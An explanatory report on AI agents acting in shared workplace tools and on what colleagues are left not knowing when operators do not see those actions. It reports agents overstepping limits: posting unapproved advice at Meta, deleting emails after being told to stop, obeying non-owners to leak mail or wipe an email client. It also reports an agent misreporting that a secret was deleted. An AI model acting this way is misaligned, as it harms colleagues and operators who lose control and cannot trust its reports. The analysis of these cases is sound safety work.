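# AI agents in shared team spaces: what happens to colleagues when the operator does not know what the agent did

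## Agents, operators and colleagues in a shared workspace

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It can answer questions like a chatbot, but it can also post messages, edit documents, file tickets and move meetings. By 2026 several large software companies were selling agents that work inside organisations, in the same chat channels, documents, code repositories, ticket trackers and calendars as the employees. A shared space is any such place that several people use. An agent's actions there can affect people who never asked it for anything, sometimes without the knowledge of the person who set it up.

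*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents in shared workspaces as a shift from tools that serve one user and wait for instructions to systems that serve many users and act unprompted. Research has mostly looked at the older pattern. The paper cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams, nearly half of which paired one person with one AI system and had the person initiate every interaction. The AI never acts unprompted in experiments of that design, so they offer little evidence about what happens to colleagues when an operator does not know what the agent did.

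### How an agent acts

At the core of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself a model can describe an email but cannot send one. For that it needs a tool, meaning an operation that some other program makes available, such as sending a message or updating a record. The developer documentation in Anthropic's *How tool use works* (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models) sets out how the two parts divide the work. For an email, it goes roughly like this:

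1. The surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools and the form that each tool's inputs must take.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of the email tool, a recipient, a subject, a text. Nothing has left the building yet.
3. The program reads the request and runs it. Now the email goes out.
4. The program passes the result back to the model, along with everything that came before.
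5. The model either produces another request, perhaps for a calendar invitation, which takes the program back to step 3, or it writes a final answer and the loop ends.

One instruction from a person can therefore set off a long chain of operations. The loop itself has no human check between a request and its execution, so the surrounding program has to pause if someone is to approve the request first. *Tool/function calling*, documentation for the open-source content management system TYPO3, describes a simple version of this pause. A gate admits or denies each tool call, and any call to a tool marked as writing something needs approval before it runs.

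The software around the model holds the permissions. A model with no tool for deleting files cannot delete one, whatever text it produces. When the software does carry out a request, it uses whatever login it holds, which may be a person's own (delegated credentials) or an account that belongs to the agent (a service account). Permission to send email ensures that the mail system will accept a message, but not that the operator would have sent it or that the recipient has any use for it.

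### Operator, agent and colleague

The operator is the person who set the agent up or gave it its task. (Some AI companies reserve the word for a business that builds products on their models.) A colleague is someone in the same team or organisation who is affected by the agent's action but did not ask for it. These roles depend on the action, so the same person can hold both at different times. Someone who asks an agent for a summary at ten o'clock is its operator, but if the same agent tags her at eleven in a ticket that another person requested, she is a colleague.

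A personal agent works for one person, usually using that person's accounts. Suppose a project manager tells her agent to keep her calendar free of clashes. On Tuesday night the agent moves a design review forward by an hour, and the designer, who had planned his morning around the old time, wakes up to a new invitation. The project manager, who is the operator, may learn about the change after the designer, who is her colleague.

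A team agent works in a shared space where several people can instruct it. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that monitors Slack, support channels and public forums and turns the feedback it finds into prioritised tickets. If an engineer receives one of these tickets, she is clearly the colleague, but the operator is harder to identify, because a co-worker built the agent, perhaps months ago, and nobody asked for this particular ticket.

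It can also be unclear who operates Claude Tag, Anthropic's team agent. According to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, an administrator with the role of Owner sets the agent up once for everybody, and by default anyone in the connected Slack workspace can then give it work in a channel. At least two people could therefore count as the operator, the Owner who configured the agent and the member who made the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) also describes an optional "ambient" mode, in which the agent flags information and follows up on quiet threads unasked. In that mode there may be no requester, which leaves only an administrator who may never have read the channel. An agent can also have too many requesters. One worker interviewed by Qadri and colleagues compared their team's agent to an intern with nine people giving it instructions.

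The vendors distinguish the two arrangements similarly. A slide in Microsoft's *Evolving channels to be the hub for collaboration in M365* pairs "Copilot as personal assistant" with "Agents as teammates", and Anthropic directs users to Claude Tag for team work in shared channels and to Cowork and Claude Code for personal work on their own files. But a single product can include both arrangements. In a one-to-one message from someone who has connected a Claude account, Claude Tag runs on that person's account. In a channel, it can use a member's own connected services for that member's requests, once the member allows it. It is therefore better to classify individual actions than whole products.

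### Three ways of not knowing

An unseen action is an agent's action that its operator neither started nor saw before it took effect. "Started" has to be read narrowly, because an operator has nearly always done something earlier that led to the action. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team. The operator who set that up in March started a routine, which is standing work that an agent carries out on a schedule or when a set event occurs. If in November the agent also comments on a colleague's spreadsheet because two figures do not match, the operator did not start that comment, because she did not request it and had no particular reason to expect it.

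People who report that they "didn't know" what their agent did can mean quite different things.

**The operator did not start the action.** A schedule, an incoming event or the model's own output triggered it. Anthropic says Claude Tag, for example, can schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project over hours or days. The operator may still see everything if she is reading the channel when the message appears.

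**The operator did not see it happen.** She may well have assigned the task herself and then gone to lunch. Much of the commercial appeal of agents is that they work unattended, so an operator who watches every step loses most of the benefit. OpenAI advertises that its workspace agents keep working while their users are away. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), promises agents that finish whole jobs and come back only when something needs approval. It includes a testimonial from a salesperson who credits the gain in efficiency to no longer verifying and reviewing the work.

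**The operator saw only a summary that left the action out.** She reads that the agent has reviewed the launch plan and resolved three open points, but not that it resolved one of them by writing to the legal department. This can happen because, in the loop described above, the model writes its final answer separately from the list of operations that the program ran. For tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, several rounds can pass before anything returns to the customer's program. The response does include what ran and what came back, but Anthropic says that in the common case the program just reads the final answer, so the operator may not know what the agent did even when a full record exists.

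An action counts as unseen when the operator neither started it nor saw it in time. How long she remains unaware of it then depends on the incomplete summary. This gap is probably the hardest for her to notice, because after reading a report she has good reason to think she is informed. A request for approval would catch an action she did not start, but it would not fix a bad summary of actions she has already approved in bulk.

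These distinctions matter to a colleague when he asks the operator about something the agent did. If she assigned the task but didn't see the agent act, she can at least explain what she wanted. If she neither started the action nor saw it, she has to look it up like anyone else, provided there is a record to check.

### The colleague's position

An operator who has missed an agent's action still knows that the agent exists and roughly what she told it to do, and she can usually change its instructions or stop it. When OpenAI assures customers that "you stay in control", "you" means the person delegating the work, who decides which tools and data the agent can use, which actions it can take and when it must ask permission. Her colleague made none of these decisions, and often he did not choose to have the agent in the workspace.

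An engineer who receives an unexpected ticket from an agent cannot see the agent's instructions. She does not know whether somebody told it to file every complaint or only the urgent ones, so she cannot tell whether the ticket is the agent's mistake or a co-worker's bad idea, or which of them she needs to correct or talk to.

Colleagues cannot see a user's exchanges with some personal agents, and this is partly by design. Salesforce's *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter* says that users' interactions with Slackbot, the company's personal agent in Slack, are invisible to everyone else. This is a reasonable protection for the user, but it means that someone who receives a resulting message cannot see the exchange that produced it. Most work with coding agents also takes place between one person and one agent, out of everyone else's sight, according to Nuñez (2026) in *Slack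 wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, an article on a Slack product that moves such work into shared channels.

Team agents can be more open. Claude Tag posts a checklist in the thread as it works, and the exchange stays visible to the whole channel. According to Anthropic, members who are signed in to their organisation's Claude account can usually also open a list of the outside services it can access. This helps people in the channel, but if the work ends in a code repository or a ticket tracker, it may reach someone outside the channel who sees the code or ticket but not the thread.

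Finally, the colleague may not know that an agent acted at all. An edit made through the operator's account looks like the operator's own. Even when an agent has its own name, people can misread what it does. One worker in the study by Qadri and colleagues described teammates who took the agent's reaction to a message as a sign that someone was dealing with the problem.

An agent's next action depends on what a model produces from a context that colleagues have never seen and that the operator may not have read. This makes agents different from the human assistants and reminder software that office workers have long dealt with. A colleague can ask a human assistant why the meeting moved, and people learn to live with a fixed reminder rule because it does the same thing every time. Still, the comparison is fair and probably holds in many harmless cases.

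### Products in use by late 2026

Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for keeping track of agents, between its launch in May and 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). This is the largest figure available, but it counts only registrations, so it can't be used to tell how many of the agents were active or ever did anything a colleague would notice. IT departments can also connect agents from other companies' platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft itself lists "who owns each agent" among the questions raised by this scale.

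Team agents reached the general market in the spring and summer. OpenAI's workspace agents became generally available to business and education customers on 22 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026). Claude Tag followed as a beta in June, with the news that an internal version was already creating 65% of the Anthropic product team's code. Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026) reports that in July the payments company Block released an open-source work chat that gives agents their own identities and permissions.

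Personal agents spread over the same months. Grok Bot opened as a beta in August to subscribers of some of the more expensive plans. According to Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Microsoft made the new home screen of its Copilot assistant generally available on 17 November, including another product named Cowork, for handing over whole workflows. On the same day, it began rolling out a separate product, Autopilot, to a first group of customers. Salesforce claims in *Meet the new Slack* that Slackbot was on course to become its fastest-adopted feature ever, but this is marketing copy and gives no number of users.

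OpenAI has taken the most recent step with its personal agents, Dots. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots take on standing assignments, keep working after the user has closed the app, and will soon have their own email addresses. They have been available worldwide since 2 December on the $20-a-month subscription tier and on business plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so employees there get a proactive agent unless somebody decides otherwise.

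## How an agent comes to act without its operator knowing

An agent can act without its operator's knowledge in at least five ways. It may run a routine she set up and forgot, answer a message that nobody addressed to it, carry her request further than she meant, send the right material to the wrong people, or follow someone else's instruction. These cases overlap, and sending material to the wrong people is a fault in how an action ends rather than how it starts. But the operator loses track of the agent at a different point in each case, so a precaution that works for one may not work for another.

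### Routines

A routine runs at set times or when an event occurs. Anthropic's *Set up routines* lists three kinds for Claude Tag: scheduled jobs, watches over other channels, and subscriptions to a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). A member of the channel writes the instruction once. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent reads the channel's open threads at nine every weekday, checks the linked tickets and pull requests, and posts a one-line status for each.

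Each run combines that stored instruction with whatever the channel and the tickets contain that morning. The model works out which threads are still open and what state they are in, and the program posts the result. The operator chose the instruction, but she hasn't seen the new inputs, and these matter more as time passes. Another of Anthropic's recipes has the agent report anything that seems to be waiting on someone. In the week she sets it up, the agent may report two late code reviews. Four months later, it could tell the whole channel that a colleague on sick leave is the cause of a delay.

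An agent that watches channels can involve people who are not in the channel where it posts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that follows three announcement channels and posts in another when something relates to user education. Someone who posts in an announcement channel may never learn that the agent passes on her news, or what wording it uses.

Anyone in the channel can edit a routine's instructions, so the person who wrote them may discover a change only when the post looks odd. The routine may also run at the wrong hour, because schedules default to UTC and Anthropic warns that the agent may guess the timezone if the request doesn't name one.

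Claude Tag's routines also keep running if their creator leaves the organisation, although they stop if someone removes her from the channel. On a literal reading, an engineer's routines would stop if she moved to another team and lost her place in the channel, but could continue if she resigned. This is probably because the routines don't depend on her accounts. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, the agent works in channels under service accounts that an administrator provides, and it has the same access whether a person or a schedule started the task. *Claude Tag*, a third-party page of notes on the product, adds that routines never use a member's personal connections. Closing the engineer's login therefore doesn't remove any access that her routines need. If she had set up a Friday digest, it would keep appearing, and perhaps nobody left in the channel would know why it skips certain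 projects, though they could see it and stop it.

A builder can also let another program, such as a support tool, start one of OpenAI's workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, that program receives confirmation that the run is in the queue, but not necessarily a link to the conversation where the work happens. Unless a developer also sets up run tracking, the program may have no link to the result.

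Notion, a company that makes shared documents and databases, sells Custom Agents that run in response to events. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* lists events such as a new comment, a changed database field, a finished set of meeting notes, a Slack message and an emoji reaction. A colleague who changes the status of a ticket may start a run without knowing that the agent exists. One Custom Agent can also hand part of its job to other Custom Agents, which adds a step between the operator and the result.

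*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. By default, the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent produces a stock reply that the software hides. Otherwise it can act, for instance by answering an email. The agent can edit its own checklist, so it may later act on instructions that no person wrote.

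In their trial, though, this hardly ever happened. The agents mostly went back to people for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The trial took place in early 2026, partly on a version of OpenClaw with known scheduling bugs, so the results may not apply well to products released since.

### Unprompted replies

With a routine, the operator did at least ask for something. An unprompted reply starts with a message that somebody wrote for other people.

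Claude Tag used to rely on a small classifier that looked at each new message by itself and decided whether to act. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (August 2026), the model now reads messages from across the channel, along with its stored notes and any standing instructions. It then chooses whether to reply immediately, start longer work in a thread, route the message to work already under way, or say nothing.

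In Anthropic's illustration, two engineers, Priya and Devon, are working on the same bug. Priya posts a theory, and Devon posts the evidence for it. Both are busy, and neither asks for help. The old classifier would have ignored both messages. The new version connects them, starts an investigation, and then opens a thread that includes both engineers.

The investigation is useful if the theory is any good. It is also a clear case of an unseen action, because nobody, including Priya and Devon, requested it.

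How much people can see depends on what the agent does. A short reply is visible at once, and anyone who knows better can correct it. People see longer work only after it has started. They can more easily miss the agent passing information between tasks, as when it uses a remark one colleague made to another in a job that a third requested last week. Silence is the hardest to interpret. The agent may have judged a message unimportant, or it may have stopped following the channel, because Claude Tag "goes to sleep" in channels where it keeps finding nothing to add and wakes when someone tags it.

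Anthropic grades the model's choices about whether to respond on how useful the comment is, how confident the model is in it, and whether some person is better placed to respond. The company reports that these choices improved by roughly 30%, but does not give the measure or the error rate behind this number. The effect of a 30% improvement on a busy channel would depend on how common mistakes were before.

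Anthropic's help pages have also differed on when the agent responds. In June, *Best practices for using @Claude* stated that by default it responds only when someone tags it. Another help page from the same month stated that it might answer a message not addressed to it when it judged a reply warranted, and that after one mention in a thread it would follow the rest. An operator who had read only the first page would have had no reason to watch for unprompted replies.

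OpenAI leaves more of this to the builder, who chooses for each Slack channel whether the agent responds only to mentions or more widely. One help page describes the wider setting as responding to every message, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* lists it as "all relevant messages", which leaves the model to judge what is relevant. OpenAI also describes an agent, built by its own product team, that answers employees' questions in Slack without being called on and can file a ticket when it finds a new issue. Someone who complains in a help channel could therefore create work for another team without meaning to.

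The table compares what can start a run in three of these products.

| Vendor and product | Clock | Event outside the conversation | Chat message that does not mention the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Tag | Yes | Update to a pull request | The model chooses among four moves, using the channel's context |
| OpenAI, workspace agents | Yes | Call from another program | The builder chooses between mentions only and a wider setting |
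| Notion, Custom Agents | Yes | Comment, database change, finished meeting notes | The builder picks the channel and can filter by keyword; the agent may still not reply |

Grok Bot has moved in the same direction. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists when an agent's work should become visible among the questions its designers had to reconsider. The company had renamed itself SpaceXSI by the time it released version 1.0 in November. The subtitle of SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertises bots that take on work without being asked, but the text below it describes bots that recognise work and *offer* to take it on. The difference is large for the operator because she can refuse an offer.

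### A request carried too far

Sometimes the operator does start the task, and the agent adds a step. The best-documented workplace case happened at Meta in March 2026.

A software engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer under the question. According to The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, the engineer had not approved the post. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and as a result engineers had access for almost two hours to company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest level of severity.

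The engineer had asked only for an analysis, but the model's output also included a request to post to the forum, and the program carried it out without pausing. The engineer lost sight of the action at that point. They presumably expected an analysis to read, but by the time it was available, everyone on the forum could read it too.

The engineer's intention is less certain. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the reply was meant only for the engineer who requested it, but that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post it publicly. If the engineer planned to check the answer and then post it, the agent skipped that review; if not, it posted an answer that nobody wanted posted. An approval step would have let the engineer check or stop the post in either case, but in the first, a hurried engineer might well have approved the same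 wrong answer.

Reports also differ on who acted on the advice. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) both say it was the employee who had asked the question. The Verge refers only to "an employee". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* refers to "a second employee", which could mean the person who asked or someone new. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* refers to "another employee", which sounds more like a third person.

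The agreement between Engadget and Privacy Guides is weak evidence, since both were retelling The Information's story. Meta's spokesperson argued that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and pointed to a label on the post and to the employee's own reply in the thread. The person most likely to reply in a thread is the one who started it, so the employee was probably the one who had asked, though it's unclear which employee the spokesperson meant. Either way, the person who asked was a colleague in the sense used here, someone who had put a question to other people and got an answer from an agent that a co-worker was running.

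Several headlines call the agent "rogue", which seems too strong. By Meta's account, it changed nothing in any system and only posted bad advice, as a person could have done. Engadget mentions other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach, so the post was one cause among several. The Verge reasonably points out that a human expert might have tested the answer before sharing it. Meta said that no user data had been mishandled, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

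A month earlier, according to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. The Decoder reports that it continued after she told it to stop. Although this was arguably a worse failure of control, Yue could see it happening, and the emails were her own. The forum agent's action was much milder, but it reached a colleague before the operator could object.

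### The right output in the wrong place

An agent can also do the task correctly but deliver the result to the wrong audience. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* reported on 26 September 2026 that Grok Bot users could link their bank, card and investment accounts and ask the bot to help manage their spending. Within about a week, a Grok Bot had posted its operator's bank balances in his company's Slack.

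*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) draws on posts by the agent's operator, Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor. The agent had produced a "monthly financial audit" with his balances and a detailed breakdown of his expenses, including card payments and the septic tank drains for a gym he was building in a barn. It posted the audit as Mac in the channel for the company's executives. To his colleagues, it would have looked as though he had decided to share his finances with them.

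When Mac confronted the agent, it replied that it was checking the channel and would delete the report if it was still up. So the agent had not deleted the report before he complained, and it had apparently not yet determined whether the report was still there. Deleting it would have done nothing about the people who had already read it.

The report may have been exactly what Mac wanted. Nobody has suggested that the figures were wrong, and the same text would have been a success as a private message. It would therefore have passed a check on output quality, and a hurried operator who read it without checking where it was going might have approved it too.

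*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. This fits SpaceXAI's description of Grok Bot at launch, in which bots share a computer of their own and sign in to the user's tools. One bot's bank report could therefore be on the same machine as another bot's Slack login. That is a plausible route for the leak, but the public record doesn't establish the exact steps.

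An agent's outputs can also reach the wrong people unnoticed. Notion tells its customers that anyone with access to a Custom Agent can see its outputs, even if they have no access to the private Slack channel that the agent drew on. A manager might set up an agent to summarise a private channel about a reorganisation, then share the agent with her whole department because it also answers questions about holidays. Each step is sensible, but the department could now see summaries of a private conversation, possibly without anyone in the channel noticing.

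Vendors have tools that limit where an agent can send its output. For example, the builder of an OpenAI workspace agent can write a constraint that allows email only to addresses at one domain. This would stop a message to an outsider, but it would not have helped Mac, whose executives were inside the company and in a channel he used himself.

### Instructions from someone other than the operator

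A team agent is designed to take instructions from many people, so an instruction from someone other than the operator is often legitimate. But the operator may have given the agent more access than she realises. OpenAI requires every app on a Slack agent to use a shared connection and recommends a service account. If a builder connects her personal account instead, OpenAI warns that other people may be able to see data and perform actions through it as her. A co-worker could then ask the agent to send an email from her account, and she might first hear of it from the recipient.

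Notion similarly warns that people without access to an agent may still be able to trigger it through a Slack channel it responds to. Anthropic has drawn a tighter line for personal accounts. According to *Claude Tag*, when the agent works in a channel through one member's own connections, other people's messages reach it as information about the task and not as instructions. This is a sensible rule, but the distinction is harder to keep than it sounds, because both kinds of text reach a language model in the same stream of words. (Some of the protection can come from the surrounding software, which can withhold the connections altogether.)

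Shapira and colleagues tested software that draws almost no such line. For two weeks in early 2026, they ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, equivalent to the operator in this report. The agents had email accounts, storage that persisted between conversations, access to shared chat servers and almost unrestricted control of their own machines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by chat and email, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break things.

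The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners. They ran commands, moved files and shared information, often when the request had no evident purpose and did not benefit the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and later the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another refused to share a sensitive detail, then disclosed it while answering a different request. A third refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

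The clearest example of an owner not knowing what his agent was doing began when a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup instead, with the researcher's approval but without asking its owner. The owner found the mail client gone and had to reinstall it by hand. The agent reported that the secret was deleted, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. Anyone who relied on the agent's report would have been wrong about both what it had done and whether it had worked.

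Shapira and colleagues documented eleven such cases, along with several failed attempts, including requests for help with forged email that the agents refused. They did not set out to estimate how often agents fail. The results show only what can happen, because the participants were looking for weaknesses, the permissions were very loose and the software was new. Few people at work are trying to trick a co-worker's agent, but many of these failures required little trickery. The agents were inclined to do what anyone present asked, and a colleague with a deadline can make use of that without any bad intent.

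### How often agents exceed their task

The best source for rates is *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, late 2026), an evaluation of personal agents. The evaluation gave assistants errands to run in a simulated world of businesses and people with working websites, inboxes and phone lines. The researchers work for Wajo, whose assistant, Fo, was one of the systems tested.

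Sixty of the tasks contain traps. In one kind, the user's wording suggests sending a message without authorising it, for example "see what Dana thinks" about an unapproved draft. The assistant should ask first, and if it does, a simulated user says no. In another, the user has mentioned something in private, such as a relative's diagnosis, that could end up in an email thread that others read. Other traps involve commitments the user never approved and claims without a source. The evaluation pairs traps with controls in which acting is the right choice, so an assistant cannot score well by refusing everything. Each system ran every task three times. Graders checked what had arrived in each mailbox and who could read it, rather than relying on the assistant's account.

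The researchers ran three models with a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. They also ran Fo with and without its guardrails, which are checks that can hold or edit a message before it leaves. The percentages below are the share of trap runs with a violation. The researchers then read every violation the graders had flagged, and the last column counts the runs that still looked like clear harms, out of roughly 170 for each system.

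| System | All traps | Contacted someone without approval | Shared a private detail too widely | Clear harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41% | 55% | 38% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 32% | 18% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 35% | 26% | 27 |
| Fo without guardrails | 12% | 9% | 21% | 5 |
| Fo | 6% | 7% | 9% | 0 |

OpenClaw, tested as installed, committed violations in 26% of its trap runs.

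A strong model with minimal instructions contacted someone without approval in about a third of the runs where the situation encouraged it. The transcripts contain several of the triggers described above. Assistants carried a request too far when they wrote to a landlord whom the user was only complaining about. They followed an instruction from someone other than the operator when they emailed a moving company because the building manager on the thread asked them to. The base model also often accepted a vendor's request to set up a monthly reminder in the user's name. This turns an outsider's suggestion into a routine, and the user could later receive its results without remembering asking for it.

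Contacting people without approval and disclosing private details respond to different remedies. All the systems in the table had the same tools, but Fo had much fuller instructions than the base models. Even without its guardrails, Fo contacted someone without approval in only 9% of runs, and the guardrails lowered that by just two points. Its rate of disclosing private details without guardrails was 21%, slightly worse than that of Claude Opus 5.5 with hardly any instructions, and the guardrails reduced it to 9%. The assistant still wrote the diagnosis into the message, but a separate check usually removed it before delivery.

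Every trap tempts the assistant to overstep, so 32% is not the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong. The base-model figures probably also overstate what users of a commercial product would see, because such a product would come with more than one sentence of instructions. The comparison with Fo comes from Fo's makers, who also judged which violations were clear harms and had not yet measured how well their automated grader agrees with human raters. The simulated people are friends, landlords and vendors rather than co-workers. The evaluation also doesn't test whether an agent speaks up at the right moment in a team channel, so the only figure for unprompted replies is Anthropic's 30%.

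The extra care inconvenienced the user and sometimes the recipient. On trap tasks, the simulated user answered Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the base models. Fo also went ahead slightly less often when it should have, in 91% of the control runs, compared with 94% to 95% for the base models. Olieslagers and colleagues found that the privacy guardrail had removed something the user wanted to share, such as travel dates or an address, from most of the messages it changed, so the recipient sometimes lacked what they needed.

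## Whose name the action carries

Colleagues look at the name above a message to judge who wrote it and whom to ask about it. When an agent sends the message, that name depends on how the agent signed in. An agent with delegated credentials uses a person's login, and one with a service account uses its own.

### One message, two logins

Suppose a project manager's agent reads a supplier's email at ten in the evening and posts in the team's channel that the launch has moved to 14 May. The manager has gone home and doesn't know about the email or the post. To post, the agent's software must give the chat system a token, a string of characters that identifies an account and works like a temporary pass. The table shows the message's path along both routes.

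| Step | Her login (delegated credentials) | The agent's login (service account) |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Weeks ago she connected her chat account and agreed that the agent could post. The token identifies her. | An administrator set up an account for the agent. The token identifies that account. |
| Permission check | The chat system checks whether she may post in this channel and whether she has let this software post for her. | The chat system checks whether the agent's account may post in this channel. Her own permissions play no part. |
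| Post | The system stores the message with her as its author. | The system stores the message with the agent as its author. |
| What the colleague sees | Her name and photo | The agent's name |

If the agent used her login, the designer on her team will think she wrote the message. His reply will go to her, and although it may surprise her, she can find out what happened. (The executives who saw Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack also saw them under his name.) If the agent used its own login, the designer knows software posted the message, and he may want to see the supplier's email before he rebooks anything. But he can't tell from the name whose task it was, so in a busy channel he may have to ask around.

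### Why Anthropic gives the agent its own account

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues for service accounts in shared channels because several people steer the agent there at once. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's login would be right for every action. The agent also keeps working long after the requester has logged off. In channels, Claude Tag therefore posts in Slack as the Claude app and opens pull requests under its own GitHub identity.

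The point about several people seems stronger than the one about night work. Software can often keep using a token while the token's owner is asleep, so night work doesn't strictly require a separate account. But her name would then appear on something she neither started nor saw.

Separate accounts also have practical advantages. Because the agent does not use anyone's personal login, nobody in the channel can use it to reach another member's private documents. An administrator can cut the agent off by revoking one identity instead of searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

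The drawback is that permissions now belong to the channel. For example, a contractor might be a member of the engineering channel but have no access to the payments repository. If an administrator has attached that repository to the channel, the contractor can ask Claude to read it and tell her what it contains. The code host receives a valid request from Claude's account and cannot detect that the answer is for someone without access. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work autonomously and for many people.

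Administrators can reduce the problem by limiting a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. On Enterprise plans they can also decide which members may use Claude. But the same article reports that the teams who get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start, and an administrator can't fully follow both pieces of advice. If one contractor in the channel may not see the payments repository, nobody else can use Claude to work with it there. Membership also changes, and whoever adds a newcomer to the channel may not realise that this gives her access to everything the agent can read there.

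Anthropic plans an optional check on the requester's own permissions, so that Claude acts only when both the channel and the person asking have access. That would prevent the contractor from using Claude to get around their own permissions. It is less clear how the check would apply to an unprompted reply, which has no requester.

Direct messages with Claude Tag run on the user's own account, and the results carry the user's name. Anthropic recommends them for work such as drafting emails. If a member lets the agent use her personal connections in a channel, Claude still replies in Slack under its own name, but any changes it makes in her connected service presumably carry hers. A colleague who has learned to identify the agent's work by the name "Claude" could therefore receive an email from the same agent with no sign of Claude on it.

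### Agent identities at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's Entra ID, a system for managing accounts and access, supports both kinds of login and a hybrid. Agents can use delegated permissions to act on behalf of users, for instance as research helpers, or sign in under their own identity to do background work such as monitoring network logs. The hybrid is a user account that belongs to the agent, which Microsoft says is for cases where an agent has to work as a user, "functioning essentially as a digital worker".

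Such an account can have a mailbox and join Teams meetings. Rebeladmin, a technical blog, gives an example whose address begins with "cs-bot-001", which makes it fairly obvious that the sender is a bot. A human-sounding name would make this much harder for colleagues to tell. Microsoft says that even its activity logs record requests from these accounts as coming from users.

Microsoft also assigns human sponsors to agent identities. Its workflows can notify managers and co-sponsors and automatically transfer the sponsorship when a sponsor changes roles or leaves, so that no agent is left without a responsible person. This addresses the Friday digest that keeps running after the engineer who set it up has resigned. It helps the organisation more than the recipient, though, because a message from the agent's mailbox still carries the agent's name, not the sponsor's.

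OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites for its user, adds a digital signature to every web request, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents. Websites can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. No other agent in the survey did this, and six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. But the signature doesn't identify the person the request was made for, and a colleague reading the result would never see it.

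### What a label tells the reader

Claude Tag uses a label in its display name to supply information that the account name leaves out. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, a reply from "Claude" followed by a task in square brackets, such as "reviewing the launch checklist", comes from a working session on that task. A reply from "Claude" alone comes from the agent's general presence in the channel, which includes its unprompted replies. Only readers who know this convention can tell from the name roughly what kind of work produced a message, and even they can't tell from it who asked for the work.

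A person who lets an agent use her login can ask it to label its own messages. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Saeed (2026), a software developer at Microsoft, describes doing this after a colleague's odd message turned out to come from an AI. He instructed his coding agent to attach an animated image of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to anything it sends his colleagues, and to explain that the message was automated. The caption reads "This reply was posted automatically by Rehan's AI agent (GitHub Copilot)." This is a good label because it identifies the sender as an agent, names the person it works for and makes clear that the message was sent automatically.

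Saeed also points out its weaknesses. An agent can fail to follow an instruction, and then the message goes out under his name with no label. Software that adds the label after the model has finished writing would be more dependable. Even then, the label can get lost when somebody copies the text into a document or quotes it in another channel. Readers can also stop noticing a banner they see forty times a day.

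Labels also differ in what they reveal about checking. "AI-generated" could describe a message that the operator rewrote twice or one that she has never seen. The recipient needs to know which, because this determines how much checking is left to do. Recipients can resent a label that shows nobody has checked the content. One respondent to a survey of roughly 990 people, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), hated getting AI-generated content with a request to verify its accuracy, as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME".

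A message with an accurate label can still be wrong. The wrong answer on Meta's forum was labeled, according to the company, but an employee followed it anyway. A label helps only if the reader has the time and knowledge to check the content, and people who ask technical questions often lack that knowledge.

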